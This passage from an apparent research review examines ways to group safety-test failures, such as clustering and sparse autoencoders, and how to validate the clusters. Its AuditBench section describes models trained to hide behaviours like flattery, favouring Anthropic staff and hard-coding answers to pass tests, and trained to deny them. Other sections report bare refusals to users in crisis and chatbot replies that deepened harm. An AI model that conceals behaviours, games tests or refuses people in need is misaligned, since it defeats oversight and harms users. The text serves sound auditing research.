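With the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.1$, a difference in the pass/fail pattern adds 81 times as much to the squared distance between two tasks as an equal difference in the text. These are some of the clusterings with different weights:

| Weight on text ($\alpha$) | Clusters | Silhouette | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks |
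|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail pattern only) | 16 | 0.21 | 81.2% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 0.12 | 86.7% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 78.6% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 0.09 | 40.0% |

Saban concludes that the pattern of failures is more useful than the text for organising failure modes. The table supports this only weakly. Each row uses a different distance measure, so the silhouette scores aren't directly comparable, and the chosen setting scored lower than two of the others anyway. Clusters based on pass/fail patterns will also naturally mix benchmarks, because the patterns contain no information about a task's subject.

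Another problem is that 55% of the entries in the pass/fail table were missing, and twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with that model's average, which gave 25 clusters. Filling the gaps with zeros gave 10.

To check that the clusters reflected real patterns, Saban ran a permutation test that kept every task in its cluster but shuffled each model's results among the tasks. This preserved how often each model failed but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. Saban recalculated the silhouette score after each of 1,000 shuffles. The shuffled scores averaged −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and none came close to the 0.140 that the real data scored in that run.

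This test is easy to pass. The algorithm chose the clusters to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data worse. Even random data would probably pass, because an algorithm can find clusters in noise that stop fitting after shuffling. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset from scratch and compare the scores. Saban decided against this because of the computation required.

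A more practical test measured whether the clusters help testers assess a new model. Saban built the clusters from 17 models, then used a small sample of tasks to estimate which clusters an eighteenth model was worst at. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking of clusters had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Tasks spread across the benchmarks gave 0.64, and random tasks gave 0.34. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better than spreading them across the clusters. Sampling by cluster also had a built-in advantage, because the goal was to rank those same clusters and only this method guaranteed tasks from each one.

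The cluster labels were also unreliable. For an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model agreed that a task fitted its cluster's label only 55% of the time.

The main dataset contained no safety prompts, but a safety tester could easily copy the design, because it needs only a table of which models failed which prompts. Its weakness is that a pass/fail pattern doesn't show why a model failed. *FailureScope* lists 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures, so those tasks all have the same pattern, whatever caused the failures. Prompts that only the target model fails would also share one pattern, even if they had ten different causes. Internal clusters could help in these cases if they really do separate mechanisms.

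### Grouping harmful responses

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* is closer to safety testing. The researchers started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They had GPT-5 turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and write messages in which each user's condition steadily worsens. Four models responded to the messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each response made harm more or less likely.

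It marked 51,693 responses as making things worse. The researchers embedded each response with the user's message and ran k-means twice, first to form four broad groups and then to divide those into 15 subgroups. GPT-5-mini named the groups and subgroups.

Two of the four groups mostly reproduce the original harm categories. In "aggression escalation", 87% of the responses came from homicide scenarios, and in "eating disorder enablement", 94% came from anorexia scenarios. This is likely because the embeddings included the user's message, which usually makes the topic clear. The other two groups, "emotional minimization" and "maladaptive support patterns", span several harms. Three of the 15 subgroups have the same name, "minimizing emotional distress", so not all of them are distinct.

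The most interesting subgroup has 810 responses, nearly all from Llama 4 Maverick, which repeatedly answered people in crisis with only "I can't help with that." A benchmark that only checks for refusals would count these as passes. The judge had marked these responses as harmful before the clustering, so the clustering did not reveal that a bare refusal can be harmful. The judge was also inconsistent, since in one of the paper's examples it rated the same words as neutral in reply to a user who had just shoved their father into a table.

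Some of the patterns the study describes would be useful to a developer, such as encouraging a user's attachment to a chatbot. Many were probably already present in the 18 cases, since the researchers designed the scenarios to preserve what had gone wrong. The researchers also did not test the subgroups on new conversations, so the patterns describe only this dataset.

### AuditBench

None of these studies compares black-box methods with methods that read a model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does, but it tested how well tools help to find a hidden behaviour rather than how well they organise prompts.

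The 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others need a trigger, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, some models were trained on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. The models were then trained not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, type of training data and method of preventing confession.

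Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about half of the test prompts before being trained not to confess. After the stronger method of training against confession, the models admitted it on about 2%.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each model's behaviour. It could chat with the model in all 13 tool configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any were right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each configuration.

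Three of the black-box tools gave the agent different ways to prompt the model: supplying the first words of a response, having the model write the user's message, or having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each tool had a basic version, in which the agent wrote its own prompts, and a "scaffolded" version, in which another model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. A seventh black-box tool gave the agent results from Petri.

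Three of the five white-box tools read the model's activations. One listed the active SAE features, another, the logit lens, showed which words a middle layer would predict, and the third used activation oracles, which are models trained to give verbal answers to questions about activations. The other two tools steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

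| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The three basic prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded first words | 51.6% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The basic and scaffolded tools give the agent the same kind of access to the model, so the difference between them must come mainly from the greater number and variety of prompts.

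White-box tools helped mostly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder hiding method. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger hiding method, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger hiding method, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

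SAE features did help in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With SAE features it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI policy led it to ask the right questions. But with each of two scaffolded tools, it succeeded in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

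The comparison disadvantaged the white-box tools that read activations, because they used the same 50 generic prompts for every model, while the scaffolded tools wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. If none of the 50 prompts mentions Anthropic, they are unlikely to activate whatever makes the model favour Anthropic's staff. The results therefore don't show how SAEs or activation oracles would perform on varied prompts. The SAE was also one of Goodfire's, so it may have lacked some harmful features.

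### Good evidence that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools produced accurate evidence about the hidden behaviour but the agent still failed to identify it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to have the model continue plain text, it never did. In other cases the tool was misleading. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

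The agent could also have the right evidence and misunderstand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Human testers could easily make the same mistake with an internal cluster. A label such as "programming problems with strict formats" may be accurate but give them no idea what the model does wrong.

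The Petri results show how seeds can narrow a search. Most of Petri's standard seeds concern sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 planted behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of their runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found the model that agrees with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents.

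### Planted behaviours are a different problem

AuditBench is good evidence about which tools help an agent find a planted behaviour, but much weaker evidence about internal clusters, partly because none of its tools grouped prompts into clusters. The SAE tool listed features token by token.

The tasks also differ. An investigator knows that the model has one hidden behaviour and gets ten guesses at it. Someone organising a safety dataset doesn't know how many unlisted failures it contains, if any, and has no answer to check against. They also have to work with the prompts in the dataset, whereas the investigator can keep asking new questions.

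Planted behaviours may also be easier to see in a model's internals than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of the model, while a failure that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. If so, white-box tools might do even worse on real failures. But a dataset with thousands of varied prompts would give these tools much more data than 50 generic ones. We can't tell from AuditBench which effect is larger.

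### What each method can and can't do

Automated red teaming can write new prompts, which clustering can't do because it only groups existing ones. But 500 successful attacks may expose one failure mode or 50, and someone has to group the results to find out.

| | Taxonomy-driven benchmark | Automated red teaming | Output clustering | Internal clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs, sometimes from many models | Internals of the target model or a reader model |
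| Source of categories | A list written by people | Seeds, diversity axes and the judge's rubric | Similar responses, errors or pass/fail patterns | Similar activations, gradients or attributions |
| Can it create new prompts? | Only if people write more | Yes | No | No |
| Main cost | Writing and checking prompts | Many calls to the searching model, the target and the judge | Running and judging every prompt, on many models for pass/fail patterns | Recording internals, plus training an SAE or computing gradients for some methods |
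| Main blind spot | Harms and wordings that nobody listed | Failures that the seeds don't lead to or the judge doesn't recognise | Different causes behind similar outputs | Failures that none of the supplied prompts trigger |

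## How can one tell whether a cluster means anything?

For each cluster, a tester usually has a failure rate, a label and some example prompts, and all three can look convincing even when the cluster is meaningless. Brain researchers demonstrated a similar problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models is open to the same kind of mistake. Attributions, probes and SAEs can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

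### Four ways a cluster can fail

A cluster may be an artefact of the algorithm. K-means draws boundaries even when the prompts are evenly spread, and it would draw them elsewhere with another random start or a slightly different set of prompts. The tester should discard a cluster whose boundaries move in this way.

A cluster can also be real but trivial. The model may process the prompts similarly only because they are all long, are all in Spanish, or all end in a question mark. A shared property is trivial only if it makes no difference to how often the model fails. Asking for a table is also a matter of format, but in the earlier fraud example it determined whether the model failed.

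Sometimes a cluster is real but its label is wrong. Suppose the prompts all read like exam questions, and most happen to be about chemistry, so a language model labels the cluster "chemistry". The developer then writes 100 chemistry prompts that don't read like exam questions, the target model refuses them all, and the developer wrongly concludes that the failure is gone.

Finally, a cluster may be real but match no concept that people have. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy (roughly, disorder) studying a unit that detects it. The unit becomes more active when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that it responds to unrelated things. A failure mode could look arbitrary for the same reason.

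### Obvious patterns can crowd out useful ones

Clustering tends to group prompts by whatever separates them most, which may have nothing to do with the tester's question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of methods for a related task, getting a model to tell true statements from false ones without human labels for the task. Several of these methods look for a direction in the model's activations that splits the statements into two groups, much like sorting them into two clusters.

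One dataset contained political comments, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. In another test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Adding a note that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation mostly changed it by less than 5. Canavan and colleagues suspect that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation. In a safety dataset, the subject of a request could well be more salient than the framing that makes the model fail.

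The methods also did poorly on rare cases. They had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which 99% were safe. Only one method had an AUROC above 0.75, and it had learned from labelled examples of an easier task instead.

Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these can go unnoticed. People use unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to check against, so nothing alerts them when a method finds the wrong pattern. A tester who gets 20 neat clusters of prompts grouped by subject won't know that a cluster of prompts framed as stories is missing. Safety testers are slightly better off, because they have judgements of the target's responses and can see whether it fails more often in some clusters than in others. Canavan and colleagues used activations from the models they tested, but they included few safety-related examples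 and did not look for new failures.

### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

If testers describe clusters by their SAE features, those features need to be meaningful. This is hard to check in a real model because nobody knows what its true features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features.

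All four SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as fairly good. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common ones. This is a problem for safety testing, where the important feature may be active on one prompt in ten thousand.

How many features an SAE recovers depends heavily on its design. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only three. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, compared with 100 in the experiment, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them.

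Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using ordinary web text, and compared them with versions whose training they had deliberately restricted. In the least restricted version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE did almost as well as a normal one. When a language model used the features' labels to predict which texts activate them, the labels scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. The restricted SAE scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan.

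Concluding that SAE features are no better than random ones would go too far. These SAEs could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component 0.6 times its length at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained by one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another design's editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6.

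Even so, the random versions did surprisingly well. In one, random weights determined which texts could activate each feature, but roughly 30% of the features still got labels that scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. A tester who finds a cluster with a well-fitting label should check how often a random baseline produces labels that fit as well.

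### A feature for "cryptographic keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how a convincing feature can mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 Small a set of 300 prompts for the task described earlier, in which a model has to work out who receives something. The model got 79.7% right. They then compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features on the failures and the successes, and 146 differed significantly even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

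The feature with the largest difference was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The obvious explanation is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys, which disrupts its answer.

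Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation by removing the feature from the model's activations. If the feature were causing the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. They also predicted failures from the raw activations, without the SAE. This gave an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the 100 most relevant SAE features, so the SAE added labels but no predictive power.

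Third, they generated the prompts with five different random seeds, including the original one. The model failed on between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts in every run, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one. The features that ranked first in the other four runs were all among the original top ten and had differences almost as large, so they were probably responding to the same prompts. Still, a tester who reported only the top feature would have given a different explanation depending on the seed.

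The failure was real and recurred on new prompts, although the explanation was wrong. It was not a safety failure. A table of failure rates for each of the eight objects would also have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to sort by object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the right word by sorting by SAE feature, without having to think of sorting by object.

### How often are the labels wrong?

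Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automatic labels by hand for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They found 19 of the 50 labels (38%) faulty:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, when the feature is about what the model will write next | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong labels was "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The last group is less serious, because a wordy label can still be accurate. Excluding that group, the rate is 32%, which is still high for a tester who plans to write new prompts from the labels. These were ordinary features from one layer of a small model, and labels for features related to harm could be better or worse.

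Automatic scores may not catch these mistakes. Parkhamchuk and Payne had experts write their own labels for 27 features after testing prompts and changing the features' activity. A language model then used each label to predict which sentences activate the feature. It was right 58% of the time with the experts' labels and 85% with automatically generated labels. For one feature, the expert's label listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%, while the automatic label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%.

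Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. This is not conclusive, because they wrote the criteria for a good label themselves, but it is plausible because the strongest activations often seem to follow a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are messier. A label based on a cluster's most typical prompts could likewise fit those prompts well and the rest of the cluster badly.

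### When there may be nothing to describe

A label can be bad because of the cluster rather than the labeller. If the members of a cluster share nothing that people can put into words, no labeller will find a good description. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) studied two collections of photographs in which every picture already had a list of attributes. Some pictures that were close together in a model's internal space had no attributes in common, while others that shared many were far apart.

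Rezaei and colleagues therefore start with descriptions and then look for failures, reversing the usual order. Another model gives each picture tags such as "grass" or "snow", and their method, PRIME, searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. It keeps a combination only if dropping any one tag would make the pictures easier to classify. For example, a classifier recognised apes 86% of the time, but only 42% when the picture contained a black ape hanging from a branch. Its accuracy was higher on pictures with only one or two of the tags "black", "hang" and "branch".

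About 100 tags give roughly 4 million combinations of up to four, so the classifier would do badly on some of them by chance. Rezaei and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a minimum number of pictures and a large drop in accuracy. They also tested the descriptions on pictures they hadn't used in the search, and generated new pictures from some of the descriptions. The classifier did badly on these pictures too.

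A safety tester could have a language model tag prompts in the same way. But PRIME can only find failures that the tags describe, and it discards rare tags. Relying on tags avoids bad labels but misses failures that people have no words for, which internal clusters might reveal. The study was on image classifiers and did not address safety.

### Are single neurons easier to read?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Several 2026 studies challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, so researchers may not need an SAE to trace how a model produces an output.

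Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated roles gradually extended a single role during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the fully trained neuron.

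*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A language model that read only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the passages used for comparison were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. The language model could also write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text.

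*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this. It examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushed the model to write "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the apostle in one of the Gospels. These contexts seem unrelated, and the neuron's automatic label didn't mention the name, so a tester who relied on the label would have missed the connection.

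The debate continues. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% depends on the chosen thresholds. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that each neuron in a simplified network will represent exactly one underlying variable under certain conditions, such as having exactly as many neurons as variables. Large language models are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

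inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raises an objection that applies directly to clusters. In some models, a "router" sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, and those neurons seem to respond to very few kinds of token. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent neatness therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. A feature may similarly look specific to fraud if a tester only sees how it behaves within a cluster of fraud prompts. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the 90% estimate.

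If neurons turn out to be readable, testers could describe clusters without training an SAE, and would avoid the problem of different SAEs finding different features. But they would still have many neurons to read, since inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that neurons are useful for safety work. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. None of these studies used neurons to cluster safety benchmark prompts.

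### Fifty clusters with nothing in them

Failure rates can mislead even if every feature and label is perfect. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 prompts into 50 clusters of 20, and the target model has a 10% chance of failing on any prompt, whatever its cluster. A typical cluster will have about two failures. The chance that a particular cluster has six or more is

$$p=\sum_{i=6}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,20-i}\approx 0.011$$

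which seems reassuringly small. But the tester is looking at 50 clusters, and the chance that at least one of them has six or more failures is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}\approx 0.43$$

So there is a 43% chance of finding a cluster where the model fails at least three times as often as average, even though the clusters have no effect on the failure rate. A language model will readily name this cluster, and the tester may then report a failure mode that doesn't exist. Trying different numbers of clusters or different layers makes a false alarm even more likely.

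The tester could require more failures before taking a cluster seriously, but would then miss some clusters where the failure rate really is high. The last column shows how often a tester would notice a cluster where the model's true failure rate is 30%.

| Failures required out of 20 | Chance of a false alarm among 50 clusters | Chance of noticing a true 30% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43% | 58% |
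| 7 | 11% | 39% |
| 8 | 2% | 23% |

Twenty prompts are too few for any threshold to work well. It's better to use the low threshold to choose clusters for a closer look, then write 50 new prompts of the same kind for each. If the true failure rate is 10%, the model has only about a 2% chance of failing ten or more of the new prompts. If the rate is 30%, the chance is about 96%.

### Five tests

Writing and judging 50 prompts for every suspicious cluster takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with tests that use the existing data.

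To check whether a cluster is stable, the tester repeats the clustering with different random starts, with some prompts left out, at neighbouring layers and with different numbers of clusters. Suppose a cluster has 20 prompts, its closest match in the next run has 22, and they share 16. Together they contain 26 different prompts, so the overlap is 16 out of 26, or 62%. If the overlap is low whenever the random start changes, the cluster is probably an artefact.

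Differences between layers are harder to interpret, because a model may compute something at one layer that it hasn't yet computed at another. Changing the number of clusters should split or merge real groups instead of scattering their members. Stability can't rule out trivial clusters, since prompts in Spanish, for example, will probably stay together in every run.

To check the clustering, the tester shuffles each feature's values among the prompts. Each feature stays as common as before, but features now occur together only by chance. The tester then clusters the shuffled data from scratch, a step that *FailureScope* left out, and checks whether the result looks as good as the original.

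To check the failure rates, the tester keeps the clusters but shuffles the judgements repeatedly, and records the highest failure rate in any cluster after each shuffle. In the example above, roughly four in ten shuffles would produce a cluster with six or more failures, so finding one in the real data would be weak evidence of a pattern.

Random shuffling destroys trivial patterns along with interesting ones, so the tester also needs comparisons that preserve the trivial ones. One is to run the prompts through a copy of the model with random weights. If the same clusters appear, the wording of the prompts is enough to explain them. Another is to compare each cluster with prompts from outside it that have the same length, language and format. If the model fails on those prompts just as often, the cluster predicts failure no better than these simple properties do.

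One test is to write a description using half of a cluster's prompts, then ask a person or a language model to use only that description to pick out the other half from a mixed set. The mixed set should include prompts that nearly belong to the cluster, because even a vague description can exclude random ones. It should also include the cluster's less typical members, so that a description that fits only the most obvious prompts scores lower. If the sorting fails for a stable cluster, the description may be wrong, or people may have no words for what the prompts share.

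The next test is an intervention, in which the tester changes the features that the cluster's prompts share and checks whether the target model responds differently. If the cluster means something, the failure rate should fall more inside it than outside, and more than it falls when the tester changes random features by the same amount. The random comparison matters because Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts fairly well even with random directions. Cho and colleagues used a weaker control in their steering test, random answers from the same cluster.

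A negative result is harder to interpret. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that several features may be jointly responsible, or that the damage may have happened at an earlier layer. The cluster may also mix several mechanisms. Testers who have only a reader model's activations can't run this test.

The last test is whether the cluster's description predicts new failures. The tester compares new prompts that fit the description with matched prompts that don't, to see whether the target model fails more often on the first set. The tester should write down the expected difference beforehand, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the original failures should write the prompts. People should check a sample of the automatic evaluator's judgements, since it may make the same mistake on the new prompts as on the old ones.

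This test is the most useful to a developer because it shows whether the failure will happen again. A cluster can pass even if the explanation is wrong. GPT-2's problem with "the keys" passed easily, even though removing the "cryptographic keys" feature made no useful difference. A tester with only one or two clusters to check could reasonably go straight to this test.

### Is an unreadable cluster worth keeping?

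Suppose a cluster is stable and has a high failure rate, but nobody can work out what its prompts have in common. The tester can still check whether it predicts failures by generating a few thousand varied prompts and comparing the failure rate of those whose activations place them in the cluster with that of the rest. If 15 out of 50 prompts in the cluster fail, compared with 10% of the others, membership in the cluster clearly helps predict failure.

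A cluster that testers can't interpret may still be worth keeping, because a developer can use a prediction without understanding it, for example by sending prompts that fall in the cluster to a human reviewer. Testers may also come to understand the cluster later. The neuron for "John" made sense once Shone and Dunlap looked at what it made the model write, so testers could try comparing the responses as well as the prompts.

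People can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody can explain it in words. Another item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts. Safety testers might similarly learn to recognise an unreadable cluster by studying its members, although nobody knows as much about how language models fail as grandmasters know about chess.

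The case against keeping the cluster is that nobody can tell when the prediction will stop working. If the cluster depends on an accidental property of the test prompts, such as the phrasing one supplier preferred, it may be useless on real users' requests, a silent failure of the kind Canavan and colleagues warn about. Retraining the model also changes its activations, so the old boundary may no longer pick out the same prompts. A developer could then see fewer failures in the cluster and wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. With a readable description, they could write the prompts again and test the new model.

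The physicist Mario Krenn reportedly finds it unacceptable for physics to end up with solutions that physicists can't understand, because understanding is the whole goal. Safety testing has a more practical goal, so a cluster that reliably predicts harmful responses is worth keeping even if people can't interpret it. But testers should treat it as a warning sign to investigate, not as a category in a published score, and should check it on new prompts every time the model changes.

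## How could internal clusters and harm categories be used together?

Testers can label each prompt with both its harm category and its internal cluster, then count failures for every combination. The category scores stay as readable as before, and testers can search the combinations for failures that nobody listed.

### The crossed table

Suppose a test set has 1,200 prompts, 400 each for fraud, weapons and privacy. Grouping the prompts by the target model's activations gives three clusters of 400. The tester reads the prompts and finds that one cluster contains plain questions, another contains stories, and the third contains requests to translate user-supplied text. The table shows the failures for each combination of harm category and cluster.

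| | Plain questions | Stories | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 180 (2%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Weapons | 8 of 120 (7%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 4 of 180 (2%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Privacy | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 120 (7%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |

Sorting prompts by both harm category and internal cluster can reveal failures that either grouping alone would hide. Suppose a model fails on 5% of the prompts in every category and every cluster, but on 60% of the fraud prompts in the translation cluster, perhaps because it refuses to write a scam email but will translate one. Real rates would rarely be this even, but a high failure rate on 20 prompts is easy to miss when the category and the cluster each contain 400.

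The tester should then write new prompts for the cells where the model often fails and for the empty cells. A cluster is a region of the model's activations, so the tester has to run each new prompt through the model to see which cluster centre is nearest. If only 10 of 50 new translation requests fall in the translation cluster, the cluster's description is probably wrong.

A cell for a given cluster and harm category may be empty because nobody thought of the combination or because the combination makes no sense. If most cells are empty and each category has its own cluster with few examples from other categories, the clusters have only reproduced the harm taxonomy.

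Crossing categories with clusters also creates many more cells, some of which will have high failure rates by chance. A set of 12,000 prompts with 12 categories and 50 clusters has 600 cells, with 20 prompts each on average. If the model fails on 10% of prompts regardless of cell, about seven cells of that size will have six or more failures. Ten clusters would give 120 cells of about 100 prompts, which is more manageable, though a rare failure could go unnoticed in a cell that large.

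The tester should leave the new prompts out of the published score. If they add 50 fraud translations and the model fails on 30 of them, the fraud score rises from 5% to 11% even though the model hasn't changed.

A cluster, or a cell like this one, should become a named category only after it predicts failures on new prompts, which is the last test in the previous section. The tester then writes a definition, such as "asks the model to translate a fraudulent text". With that definition, anyone can sort prompts into the category by reading them, whichever model they are testing.

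### Comparing models and versions

Until a cluster has a written definition, it is specific to the model that produced it. The simplest way to reuse it is to save its prompts and give them to the next model. The failure rates are then comparable, but the new model may group the prompts differently, just as the two small models in the study by Franco and colleagues differed from each other.

Another option is to translate between the models' activations. *PRISM* (2026), which studies interventions on models that use tools, points out that a direction can't simply be copied, because the two models' activations have different coordinates. Its method gives both models the same harmless prompts and fits a linear map from the source model's activations $A_S$ to the receiving model's activations $A_R$:

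$$A_R(x)\approx W A_S(x)+b$$

A tester could apply this map to a cluster centre to estimate where it lies in the other model. Because the map is fitted to harmless prompts, it may be least accurate for harmful ones.

An undated research sketch, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, used a similar map on seven models. It took each model's direction from safe prompts to unsafe ones, mapped it into a reference model, and combined the mapped directions into shared ones. The mapped directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 with the shared direction. This is partly because each shared direction combined only three or four models' directions, including the one being compared.

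For Mistral-7B, the shared direction separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the model's own direction, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.68. For LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.23, so the shared direction usually ranked safe and unsafe prompts in the wrong order. No single threshold worked for every model. Clusters would probably be harder to transfer between models, because a cluster needs a boundary as well as a direction.

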